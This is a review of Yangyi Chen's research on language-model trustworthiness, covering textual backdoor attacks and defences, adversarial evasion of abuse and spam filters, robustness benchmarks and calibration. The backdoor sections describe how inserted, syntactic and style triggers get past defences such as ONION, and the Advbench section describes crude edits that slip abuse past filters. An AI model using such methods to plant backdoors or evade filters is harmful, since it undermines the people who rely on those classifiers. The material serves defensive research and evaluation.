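# Yangyi Chen on the trustworthiness of language models: security, robustness and calibration

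## Backdoors and the case for realistic attackers, 2021 to 2022

Yangyi Chen is a machine-learning researcher who has written on the security, robustness and calibration of language models. Chen studied software engineering at Huazhong University of Science and Technology from 2018 to 2022. As an undergraduate, Chen was a research intern under Zhiyuan Liu in Tsinghua University's natural language processing group and worked closely with Fanchao Qi there. Chen began a PhD under Heng Ji at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2022 and is now a research scientist at the chip maker NVIDIA. Chen does not seem to have written any one text on what makes a language model trustworthy, so readers have to piece the view together from a series of papers. Nearly all of these papers are joint work, so most of their claims are the group's rather than Chen's alone.

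Chen's work on the trustworthiness of language models began with papers on security. Three claims recur in it: security research should start from attackers who could plausibly exist, common robustness tests mislead, and the main fault in calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) is high confidence in wrong answers.

The papers of 2021 and 2022 concern pre-trained language models, mostly BERT, which Google released in 2018. A developer trains such a model once on a very large body of text, and other people then adapt, or fine-tune, it to a task such as filtering spam. Pre-training costs much more than fine-tuning, so most users build on models and datasets they did not make. This gives an attacker two openings.

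An attacker can target a text classifier through its input or its training. Suppose a classifier F is given a text x whose correct label is y. An adversarial sample is an altered text x′ whose correct label is still y, but for which F(x′) ≠ y. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model still gives F(x) = y on ordinary inputs, so tests on ordinary data won't reveal the backdoor, but it returns a label of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. How much either attack matters depends on the threat model, which is the researcher's assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

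### ONION

Before 2021, almost every published text backdoor used an inserted trigger, either a rare meaningless word or a fixed sentence. The only defence designed for text, BKI, searched the training data for suspicious words. This helped people who trained a model on someone else's dataset, but not those who downloaded a finished model without its training data, which was already more common.

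Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a defence that works for both users, because it inspects each input as it arrives at the finished model. Qi and Chen contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2021. The idea is that an inserted trigger makes a sentence read badly, and that a second, ordinary language model can locate the damage. ONION uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to compute the sentence's perplexity, a number that is high when the text is improbable and low when it is fluent. Call it p₀. The defence then deletes the words one at a time and recomputes, so that pᵢ is the perplexity of the sentence without word i. The suspicion score of that word is

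fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A large positive score means the sentence reads much better without the word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender uses clean data to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

One of the paper's examples is a film review with the non-word "mn" inserted as a backdoor trigger. ONION removed "mn", so the backdoor did not activate. It also removed the word "screen" by mistake, but this did no harm.

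Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles, using five attacks against BERT and an older type of network. The attack success rate, here the share of trigger-carrying inputs that receive the attacker's label, fell by 56 percentage points on average, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.99 points. A breakdown for one rare-word attack on film reviews shows fairly clearly that the defence works by removing the trigger. The attack succeeded every time ONION missed the trigger, however many other words it deleted, but only 18% of the time when ONION removed it. The scoring is rough. Only 56% of the words ONION deleted from poisoned reviews were triggers, and it caught about three quarters of the triggers.

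ONION was less effective against inserted sentences, since each word in a fluent sentence looks normal. In attacks on BERT using film reviews, it lowered the success rate of a sentence trigger by 24 points, compared with 62 for a rare word. Using ONION to clean the training data lowered the sentence trigger's success rate against BERT by less than 3 points, because the words left behind still worked as a trigger.

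ONION has remained a point of comparison for later work. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) presents a defense that lowered attack success by about 4 points more than ONION on average and ran three times as fast. ONION is inherently slow because GPT-2 has to process the text again for every word in it. The paper also reports that ONION could not stop the attacks on long film reviews. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes ONION as a way of finding triggers in program code.

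### Triggers without an odd word

ONION depends on the attacker leaving an odd word in the text, and the same group soon showed that attacks can work without one. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), to which Qi, Li and Chen contributed equally, used a sentence's grammatical structure as the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time on every dataset against BERT and the older network, a rate similar to that of the insertion attacks.

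It matters more here whether a defender would notice the attack. The researchers mixed 40 poisoned film reviews with 160 normal ones and asked annotators which ones a machine had altered. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of poisoned reviews the annotators found with the share of their accusations that were right, on a scale up to 100. The annotators scored 87 on inserted sentences, 73 on inserted words and 10 on the structural trigger. ONION also did poorly against the structural trigger, cutting that attack's success by less than 1.2 points. It cut the success of the older attacks by a little over 40 points on average (nearer 34 for inserted sentences, going by the paper's own figures).

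Two other defences worked only somewhat better. When each input was translated into Chinese and back, the structural attack still succeeded 84% to 92% of the time. Rewriting every input into one very common sentence pattern, a defence designed only for this attack, reduced the success rate to between 57% and 69% but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 to 12 points. The authors called both defences impractical. As a long-term solution, they proposed that a trusted body publish signed datasets and models, though they added in a footnote that new attacks would still appear.

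Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, did something similar with writing style, for adversarial samples as well as backdoors. They observed that both kinds of attack exploit features irrelevant to the task. A film review's sentiment does not depend on its register, yet changing the register flipped the verdict on more than 90% of reviews. ONION lowered the success of the style backdoor by 0.83 of a point on average. They limited the adversarial attack to 50 queries to the victim model per text, because nobody can query a real system without limit. This restriction is an early sign of the argument Chen would make the next year. Another is that human judges found that only 49.5% of the attack's adversarial samples kept their original sentiment, a problem that Chen and others took up properly in 2023.

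Chen lists four more backdoor papers from these years at Tsinghua and just after. Chen and Qi shared the lead on *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks*. Others led a study of prompt-based learning and two papers on defences, *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender* and *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models*.

### Sorting the scenarios

By 2022, researchers had published many backdoor attacks with success rates near 100%, and it was hard to tell which ones posed a real threat. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), Ganqu Cui, Lifan Yuan and colleagues attributed this to loose threat models. Cui and Yuan designed the study and wrote the paper, and Chen helped build its software toolkit and run the experiments.

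To address this, they classified attacks by what the attacker releases. An attacker who publishes a dataset can alter examples but knows nothing about the model a victim will train on them, and the victim can inspect the data. An attacker who publishes a poisoned general-purpose model controls its training but cannot know the victim's task. Only an attacker who publishes a model already fine-tuned for a task has access to the data, the training and the task, and even then the victim may train the model further.

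Those distinctions made the reported success rates somewhat less impressive. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned two published backdoored models on clean data for four tasks, and each backdoor survived on only one or two of them. In one of the models, the triggers still worked 73% of the time on film reviews and 80% on hate speech, but only 2% on news topics and 1% on spam. Among models already fine-tuned for a task, one attack's success rate fell from 100% on short film reviews to 17% after the researchers trained the model further on a larger set of long ones.

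The study also measured stealth and validity, which earlier papers had mostly left out. For stealth, it recorded how much the trigger raised a text's perplexity and number of grammatical errors. For validity, meaning whether the altered text still says what the original said, it used a separate model that scores the similarity of two sentences. Inserted words scored 93 for similarity, inserted sentences 84, the structural trigger 66 and the style trigger 59. So the two attacks that human inspectors had hardly noticed, both from Chen's own circle, also altered the meaning most. Models with no backdoor gave the attacker's label to around 20% of the inputs containing triggers, so some of the success reported in the attack literature was not due to backdoors.

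Defences also performed poorly. When applied to incoming film reviews, ONION cut the success rate of the rare-word attack from 100% to about 21%, but the sentence, structure and style attacks all stayed above 80%. CUBE, the defence proposed in the same study, groups the training examples by the model's internal representation of them and discards the small clusters. It lowered the success rate of the structural attack from 86% to 46% and that of the style attack from 77% to 22%. But CUBE needs the training data, and the study found no satisfactory defence for people who download a finished model. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) still describes structural triggers as an unsolved problem for earlier defences, including ONION.

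### Who attacks a spam filter?

Chen's fullest statement about threat models is *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, October 2022), which concerns adversarial samples. According to its acknowledgements, Chen made the original proposal and wrote the text, while Hongcheng Gao ran the experiments, so it is the safest guide among the security papers to what Chen personally thought.

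The question in the title comes from research on images, where an attacker can change a few pixels so slightly that nobody sees a difference. Researchers there made invisibility part of the definition of an attack. In text, readers can see any changed letter, but researchers who designed text attacks kept the ideal by limiting how far a sample could drift from its original.

Chen and colleagues attribute the confusion to the different purposes for which researchers use adversarial samples. Researchers use them to expose security risks, evaluate how a model handles unusual input, explain its decisions, and augment its training data. These purposes call for different samples. Someone augmenting training data has good reason to insist on small, clean edits, but someone trying to get abuse past a filter cares only that readers still understand the insult. The only feedback that person gets is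 whether the post went up.

Judged by that person's situation, most of the security literature goes wrong in four ways, according to the paper:

- It assumes access to the victim model's confidence scores or gradients (the internal signals used in training), when a real attacker has decision-only access: pass or reject.
- It requires edits that are hard to notice, which the attacker does not need.
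- Its methods query the victim model hundreds of times for a single text.
- It pictures the attacker as an expert with language models and lexical databases to hand, when in practice anybody can be one.

The paper then re-ranks the attacker's goals. The main ones are to get past the detector, keep the malicious meaning, and use few queries and little computation. Small edits and good prose are secondary, and the attacker sacrifices them when they conflict with the main goals.

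Some of the paper's criticism applies to Chen's own earlier work. It cites the 2021 style attack as an example of needless concern with fluency and of reliance on language models, and says such paraphrasing attacks are unlikely in reality. It also cites an attack Chen co-led in 2021 as one of several that tried to save queries with limited effect.

The paper bases its picture of the real attacker on five doctored posts from Chinese social media, the experience of practitioners, and a study by Kan Yuan and colleagues (2019), which found that the images used in illicit online promotion were made with simple tricks. This evidence shows that crude attackers exist, but not how common they are or that skilled ones are rare. The point that real attackers see only a filter's decisions needs less support, because few websites would show every user their filter's confidence scores.

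### Advbench

To apply this argument, Chen and colleagues collected ten datasets under the name Advbench (a later, better-known dataset of harmful requests is also called AdvBench). The collection has two datasets for each of five security tasks: misinformation, disinformation such as fake reviews, toxic language, spam, and leaks of sensitive information. Earlier attack papers had mostly tested on film reviews, news topics and logical inference between sentences, where attackers have little to gain. All the attacks targeted one model, BERT-base, whose accuracy before any attack was between 92% and nearly 100%, and every method had decision-only access. Chen and colleagues compared five published methods with a simple heuristic of their own, which makes crude edits that need no expertise.

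Under those conditions, the attacks were much less dangerous. On the two spam datasets, no method succeeded more than 6.5% of the time, and on one of the misinformation datasets the best result was 7.2%. Toxic language was easier to get past the filter. The table shows results for HSOL, a dataset of tweets, and human ratings of whether the abusive meaning survived in samples from both toxic datasets. Three annotators rated each sample from 0 (lost) to 2 (intact).

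| Method | Success on HSOL tweets | Average queries | Validity on toxic text (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| The authors' heuristic | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

The top four methods replace whole words, and their low validity is the most damaging result in the paper. BERT-Attack got more than half of the tweets past the filter, but mostly by making them no longer abusive, which defeats the abuser's purpose. DeepWordBug, an older method that alters individual characters, had a higher raw success rate than the heuristic but kept much less of the meaning.

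The heuristic's lead is narrower than the authors' summary suggests. On success rate alone, it came first on four of the ten datasets and BERT-Attack on five. On disinformation, DeepWordBug scored a perfect 2.00 for preserving meaning, against the heuristic's 1.78. The authors also tuned their method for each task and scored it by priorities they had just set themselves. The comparison on defence holds up better. They ran what they considered the best available defence, which looks for rare words standing in for common ones. On the HSOL tweets, it undid 85% of TextFooler's successful samples and 13% of the heuristic's. A defence built against word substitution was always likely to struggle with other edits, but this is more or less the paper's complaint, that researchers had been building defences against each other's attacks.

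Noticeable edits may hurt an attacker more than the paper suggests. On the HSOL tweets, which average 14 words, the heuristic changed more than a thousand characters per post. Any reader would see that something was off, but the validity score measures only whether the abuse is still there. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news will get more of the response the sender wants if they read naturally, and they mean only to give fluency a lower priority where goals conflict.

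Tonni, Faustini and Dras take the objection further in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025). They describe the 2022 argument and reply that in many cases the attack also has to work on a human reader. A fake review has to get past the filter and then persuade a shopper without seeming machine-made. A phishing email has to look plausible to people who have learned to distrust clumsy prose. They quote Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), who hold that unnatural-looking text has a negligible effect on people even when it defeats the classifier. Tonni and colleagues propose replacing "imperceptible" with degrees of suspiciousness, which they collect from human raters and train a model to predict.

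The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have different readers in mind. Someone who posts abuse doesn't need to hide the tampering from the audience, so the 2022 ranking seems right for that attacker. A fraudster has to deceive the reader as well as the filter, so fluency should be one of the fraudster's first goals. Advbench's five tasks include fake reviews and spam, so a single ranking for all five is too coarse, even by the paper's own principle that the attacker's real aims should decide the ranking.

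Chen and colleagues tested only one victim model, BERT-base, because of limited computing power, and left other architectures and training methods to later work. The low success rates on spam may therefore reflect properties of BERT-base or of those datasets as much as the difficulty of attacking a model when the attacker sees only its decisions.

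## Why common robustness tests mislead, 2023

In 2022, Chen and others distinguished four uses of adversarial samples, one of which was evaluation. A tester alters some inputs, runs the model on them, and takes the drop in accuracy as a measure of robustness, meaning how well the model handles text unlike its training text. Two papers Chen worked on in 2023 found, between them, that easy test sets make a model look more robust than it is, and that heavily altered inputs make it look less robust because many of them have lost the meaning the test assumes they still have.

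### Altered text that has lost its meaning

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) addressed the altered inputs used in robustness tests in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. Chen and Ganqu Cui proposed the study and wrote the paper.

Chen and colleagues had three complaints about existing robustness tests. First, testers usually ran a single attack, chosen more or less by intuition, or one fixed set of hard examples, so they measured only a few of a model's weaknesses. Second, they copied their settings and metrics from research where attackers and defenders try to beat each other, without asking what somebody choosing a model needs to know. Third, they screened out bad samples with one fixed threshold, such as a minimum similarity to the original sentence, whatever the attack. This can discard usable samples. For example, a film review with "chancs" typed for "chances" may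 fail a fluency check, although such typos are common and readers understand them.

Their alternative is a toolkit called RobTest, which alters text along eight dimensions. The table lists each dimension and the kind of person it is meant to simulate. The last two columns show how many altered texts human raters judged valid at two degrees of alteration.

| Dimension | What changes | Simulates | Valid at 0.1 | Valid at 0.5 |
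|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Characters dropped, added, replaced, swapped or repeated | Users, attackers | 94% | 6% |
| Glyph | Characters become lookalikes | Users, attackers | 98% | 86% |
| Phonetic | Words respelled to sound the same | Users, attackers | 100% | 100% |
| Synonym | Words become dictionary synonyms | Users | 32% | 14% |
| Contextual | Words become others that a language model finds plausible | Users | 44% | 20% |
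| Inflection | Word endings | Users | 100% | 98% |
| Syntax | The sentence's grammatical pattern | Users | 28% | 2% |
| Distraction | Irrelevant text at the end | Attackers | 94% | 82% |

A degree of 0.5 does not mean the same amount of damage in every row of the table, because degree has three definitions. For the three character-level dimensions, it is the share of characters changed. (The table gives the attacker's version of these dimensions. The user's version allows one change per word.) For the next three, it is the share of words changed. For the last two, it is how far the sentence moves in a numerical representation of its meaning.

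On average, annotators found only 25.5% of the samples from a contextual attack valid, 20.0% from a synonym attack, and 31.5% from a typo attack. Three annotators rated 50 samples for each figure, and every sample had already fooled a model. They accepted a sample only if the original label still applied, the meaning behind the label survived, and the text was readable.

In one of the paper's examples, BERT-Attack changed a review beginning "I love the way" to "I hate the way", but the test still counted "positive" as the correct answer. The test therefore marks a model wrong for correctly answering "negative", so scores on heavily altered text understate robustness.

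Low scores reflect real fragility when an attacker changes 5% or 10% of the characters, because the annotators rated at least 94% of the successful samples as valid. But for word substitution, they accepted only 44% of the synonym samples and 46% of the contextual ones, even at the lightest degree tested, 5% of words.

### Average case, worst case and one final score

A tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. RobTest generates at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree of alteration. The usual measure was the worst case, which counts a text as a success only if the model gets every version right. Chen and colleagues added an average case, the share of versions the model gets right. The worst case reflects how the model would fare against an attacker who can keep trying, while the average case is closer to what ordinary users would experience.

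The gap between average-case and worst-case scores is large. RoBERTa-base, a 2019 refinement of BERT, classifies 95.3% of unaltered film-review sentences correctly. With typos in 5% of the characters, its average-case score is 90.1% and its worst-case score is 35.5%. A worst-case score can fall but not rise as the tester tries more versions of each sentence, so two such scores are comparable only if the testers tried about equally hard.

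Chen had argued in 2022 that a realistic attacker sees only a model's decisions. A tester normally has access to the whole model, so RobTest can also use the model's confidence scores to find and alter the most important words. In the typo test, this produced a much lower average-case score than random typos did, but a higher worst-case score. Chen and colleagues think the worst-case score was higher because altering only the important words leaves fewer versions to try.

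The last step combines the results at different degrees into one score. Let θ₁ be the score under the heaviest alteration and θₙ the score under the lightest. The running score V starts at V₁ = θ₁ and then follows

Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues used 0.5. From heaviest to lightest, RoBERTa-base's worst-case scores on the typo test are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.1, 13.5 and 35.5. Each step averages the running score with the next result, which gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.28, 1.19, 7.34 and finally 21.4. Half of the final score comes from the lightest alteration and a quarter from the next lightest. A plain average of the seven results would be 7.4.

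The paper's advice on choosing β is backwards. It recommends a smaller β for high-stakes applications because it says this gives heavily altered samples more weight. But the formula as printed multiplies the latest result, which is the one for the lightest alteration, by 1 − β, so a smaller β gives heavily altered samples less weight. On the same seven results, β = 0.1 gives a final score of 33.2 and β = 0.9 gives 5.0, so following the advice would give a high-stakes system a more flattering score.

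The rule also depends on light alteration mostly preserving meaning. This is true of typos but not of synonyms. With inflection, there is little need to discount heavily altered samples, because nearly all of them are still valid. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues suggest weighting each degree of alteration by the raters' figures instead, which seems a better rule. Still, the degree of alteration tracked the raters' judgements more closely than the filters in general use, which were grammar errors, sentence similarity and perplexity.

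### Test sets that are too easy

Researchers can test robustness by altering text or by collecting it from another source. Test data are in-distribution when they resemble the training data, as when a researcher sets aside a tenth of a collection of Amazon reviews for testing. They are out-of-distribution when they come from a different source or style, such as tweets.

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Lifan Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued that commonly used out-of-distribution datasets were often too easy. Yuan led the work and Chen was second author. Their main example is T5-large, a Google model, which they trained to sort Amazon reviews into positive, neutral and negative. It scored 90.94% on held-out Amazon reviews and 92.69% on IMDb film reviews. It scored lower on SST, another set of film reviews (75.16%), on SemEval tweets (49.90%), and on DynaSent, whose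 sentences were gathered to be hard for sentiment models (47.38%).

A researcher who tested only on IMDb would have concluded that the change of source did no harm. But IMDb is an easy test partly because its reviews are all either positive or negative, so the model never has to recognise a neutral one.

Yuan and colleagues proposed three rules for building a better benchmark:

- The training dataset should be large and varied.
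- The test datasets should come from other sources and differ from it in meaning, as measured by a model that scores how similar texts are.
- The change of dataset should cause a marked fall in performance.

The result, BOSS, has 20 datasets covering five tasks, with one training dataset and three out-of-distribution test datasets for each task. The tasks are judging sentiment, detecting toxic language, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), answering questions by picking words out of a passage, and finding the names of people, places and organisations.

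The group then tested whether models that score better on data like their training data also score better on data unlike it, called out-of-distribution data. They trained many models, varying their size, the amount of data, the length of training and the number of trainable parameters, and plotted one score against the other. In sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and most toxic-language tests, the two scores rose together in a straight line. In question answering, the out-of-distribution score rose slowly up to a point and then much faster. In natural language inference, it fell at first and then rose, in a V shape.

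One dataset, AdvCivil, fitted none of these patterns. The group had made it by using the attack from Chen's 2022 paper to add typos and distracting sentences to online comments, then having people check the results. Models that did better on the original comments did worse on AdvCivil.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the bends to shortcuts. In their account, a model first learns features that happen to predict the answer in its training data, such as words shared by two sentences, and only later learns the task. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer. The plots are weaker evidence for exactly three patterns than for the broader claim that progress on familiar data can fail to carry over to unfamiliar data.

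Methods designed to improve robustness hardly helped. The group compared plain fine-tuning with five of them: random word edits to the training data, training on small adversarial changes to the model's internal inputs, two modified training objectives, and a combination of models. Only the adversarial method, FreeLB, did better than plain fine-tuning on more than half of the datasets. By the paper's figures, it gained an average of about 0.9 points on the 15 out-of-distribution datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still lists BOSS among the benchmarks in use, notes that computer vision researchers had similarly found that careful ordinary training matched many specialised methods.

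The larger general-purpose models of 2023 did better than small fine-tuned models on unfamiliar data but worse on familiar data. With a few Amazon reviews in its prompt as examples, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 87.75% on Amazon reviews, slightly below the small fine-tuned model. On DynaSent it scored 77.18%, while the small model scored 47.38%. In name-finding, however, the small models were ahead on every dataset, often by a wide margin. Yuan and colleagues warn that the large models may have read some of the test data during pre-training. Only text published after the models' training data were collected is certain to be new to them.

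### Choosing tests by the size of the drop

One objection to the third rule is that if researchers pick datasets because a model does badly on them, the model will do badly on the benchmark. Under this rule, the group left out a hate-speech dataset because the model still scored above 80% on it. They also left out two inference datasets on which accuracy fell from 89% to about 78% and 76%, which they called little degradation.

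Their rule about similarity was more flexible. They rejected the inference dataset SNLI as too similar to the training data, with a similarity of 47 on a scale where identical datasets score 100, but kept WANLI, with a similarity of 85. They reasoned that some resemblance was to be expected because WANLI's makers had built it from the training dataset. The model scored 87% on SNLI and 63% on WANLI, so in effect they gave more weight to a dataset's difficulty than to its difference from the training data.

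All of this is acceptable in a benchmark for comparing methods, which needs room for improvement. BOSS shows that robustness can fail badly when the source of the data changes, and that a researcher who picks a convenient dataset may never find out. But it doesn't measure how often robustness fails in actual use, because its 15 test datasets were not chosen to represent what users send.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) chose popular tests, collecting the pairs of training and test data that recur in 177 publications. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. For 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on the unfamiliar set, so those pairs had little further use as tests. Models still failed on many other pairs, including nearly all those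 for checking claims and recognising paraphrases.

This supports the complaint about easy tests, but the results for sentiment analysis differ widely. Gupta and colleagues found sentiment classifiers largely robust, while in BOSS a sentiment classifier falls to 47%. Much of that difference comes from the choice of datasets, which is a good reason to distrust general claims about whether sentiment analysis is robust.

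Gupta and colleagues also found that the usual measure exaggerates the success of adversarial attacks, because it counts any altered input that changes a model's correct answer. They counted an altered input only if its true label stayed the same and a simple detector failed to spot the alteration. One attack's success rate against GPT2-XL then fell from 94.9% to 6%, an extreme case because they had trained the detector on samples from that attack. The detector had not seen DeepWordBug, but that attack's success rate on natural language inference still fell by 51.5 percentage points. For three of the five attacks, about 40% of the alterations changed the true label, which agrees with the raters' findings in RobTest. GPT-4 judged whether the label had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%.

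A large drop may not even be informative. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, then checked which test datasets produced a similar ranking. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the ordinary in-distribution test scored 0.70. Of two datasets in BOSS, NewsQA scored 0.75 and SearchQA scored 0.25.

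Of the question-answering datasets in BOSS, SearchQA shows the biggest drop, from 93% to 37%. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that it mostly tests whether models can handle its unusual format, which strings together search results with markers between them. If so, it met the third rule for the wrong reason. But they studied only small models and a handful of shortcuts, so SearchQA may well expose other weaknesses.

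### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos still lowered performance in every model family tested, including the larger models. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. With a 10% typo rate, Qwen models did almost as well on natural language inference as they did without typos. On school mathematics problems in several languages, their accuracy fell from around 40% without typos to around 27% at the highest typo rate, 70%. The 2023 papers mostly tested classification, where newer models can often work out what a garbled sentence meant, so those papers may miss the tasks where typos now do the most harm.

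A good score on clean text is still a poor guide to robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models identify what a user wants from a short request. Typos lowered accuracy more than missing punctuation, lower-case text or swapped words. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean text, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used 500 requests and one random set of alterations, so the exact ratio may change in a repeat test, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size.

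Changes in the source of the data still matter. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes detectors of machine-written text that score well on data like their training data but far lower on unseen benchmarks. Training them on several benchmarks at once helped but did not close the gap.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that the usual corrections account only for observable differences between datasets. They calculate how bad performance could get for a given strength of the unobserved differences. This gives a worst case without searching for the hardest dataset, but it depends on the strength the researcher assumes.

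Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, come closest to the question BOSS leaves open, because they test on requests that people really sent to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests from one period, user group or place, and tested them on requests from another. They then used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on requests like the test ones. The model trained on different requests lost 73% of the comparisons on average.

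The 73% figure is how often the models lost to a better-prepared rival, so it doesn't mean that 73% of the answers were bad. The results also varied widely around this average. Models trained on earlier requests lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, a fairly modest disadvantage. Models trained on a different user group or place lost about 88% and won 2% or fewer. Differences in the requests don't fully explain this gap, since by the study's main measure, requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different periods. Part of the reason may be that in the comparisons over time, the rival's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had more in common.

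## Confidence in wrong answers, 2022 to 2024, and what later work found

A fall in accuracy does less harm if the model's confidence falls too, because people then know which answers to check. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) found that confidence mostly doesn't fall with accuracy. They concluded that the main problem is overconfidence in wrong answers, and that larger models don't fix it. Chen and Lifan Yuan contributed equally to the paper.

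A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it picks. It is calibrated if confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the test examples by confidence, divide them into groups, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average gap, weighted by group size:

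ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of examples in group m and n is the total. Chen and colleagues used 100 groups of equal size.

They added two measures because, in practice, a user may reject a right answer when the model's confidence is low, or accept a wrong one when its confidence is high. The first is one minus the model's average confidence in correct answers, the second is its average confidence in wrong ones, and ideally both are low.

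### What a low ECE can hide

One of their tests used T5-base on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. T5 was right 86.50% of the time, with an average confidence of 94.85% and an ECE of 8.35 points. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 84.12%, so the scores gave users little warning of errors, even though the ECE looks tolerable.

A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores l by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

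P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. This cut the ECE to 2.75, but confidence in wrong answers was still 74.22%.

On ANLI, a harder set whose examples people wrote to fool language models, accuracy fell to 31.31%, about what guessing among three answers would give, but average confidence was still 85.58%. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives 30.53% and 93.77%.) A T5 model trained on film reviews had an average confidence of 84% when the input was a string of random words.

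High confidence in wrong answers isn't always a calibration fault, though. Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence in its wrong answers is still 90%. The new measure adds a check on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which probably matters more to a user than ECE does.

### Why more training didn't help

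Chen and colleagues varied six factors that affect how closely a model fits its training data: dataset difficulty, the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the number of adjustable parameters, model size, and whether the model was pre-trained. The results followed a common pattern with two states.

In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise. ECE falls when accuracy rises faster and grows when confidence rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy has levelled off but confidence keeps rising, so ECE grows. Confidence in wrong answers rises in both states.

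They therefore disputed two published conclusions, that larger models are better calibrated and that pre-training improves calibration. The evidence on size came from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tasks on which accuracy could still rise a lot, so larger models were still under-fitted. On a dataset of Yahoo questions, where accuracy had levelled off, increasing the size of T5 and RoBERTa only raised their confidence, and ECE went up. Pre-training lowered ECE on the two easier datasets but made little difference on the other two. Larger size and pre-training both raised confidence in wrong answers.

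These results limit the older conclusions more than they overturn them. The rise in confidence in wrong answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it can happen in a perfectly calibrated model. If the imaginary model above improved from 60% to 90% accuracy and its confidence kept pace, its confidence in wrong answers would also rise from 60% to 90%. The over-fitted state is better evidence, because confidence grows without any gain in accuracy.

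### Training a model to spot errors

Chen and colleagues then compared existing remedies. Training on randomly edited text and combining several models barely helped. Methods they called "learnable", which train a model on examples to judge whether an answer is right, helped much more.

They first trained T5 on the main task and ran it on held-out examples, recording each input, T5's answer and whether it was right. They then trained a calibrator on those records. It reads the input and the answer and predicts "True" or "False", and the probability of "True" becomes the new confidence. The calibrator can be a separate T5 or the original model with further training.

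The table gives T5's results, in percent, on MNLI, Amazon review sentiment, and ANLI, an out-of-distribution test for the model trained on MNLI.

| Test set | Method | ECE | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary training | 8.35 | 96.53 | 84.12 |
| MNLI | Temperature scaling | 2.75 | 91.56 | 74.22 |
| MNLI | Separate T5 calibrator | 12.24 | 84.65 | 45.84 |
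| MNLI | Same model, both tasks at once | 17.65 | 82.85 | 35.64 |
| Amazon | Ordinary training | 4.86 | 97.03 | 82.05 |
| Amazon | Temperature scaling | 1.39 | 92.26 | 73.20 |
| Amazon | Separate T5 calibrator | 20.65 | 76.98 | 3.40 |
| Amazon | Same model, both tasks at once | 20.15 | 77.62 | 5.09 |
| ANLI | Ordinary training | 54.27 | 83.78 | 86.41 |
| ANLI | Temperature scaling | 44.17 | 73.13 | 76.56 |
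| ANLI | Separate T5 calibrator | 38.68 | 34.16 | 45.11 |
| ANLI | Same model, both tasks at once | 46.06 | 31.60 | 41.76 |

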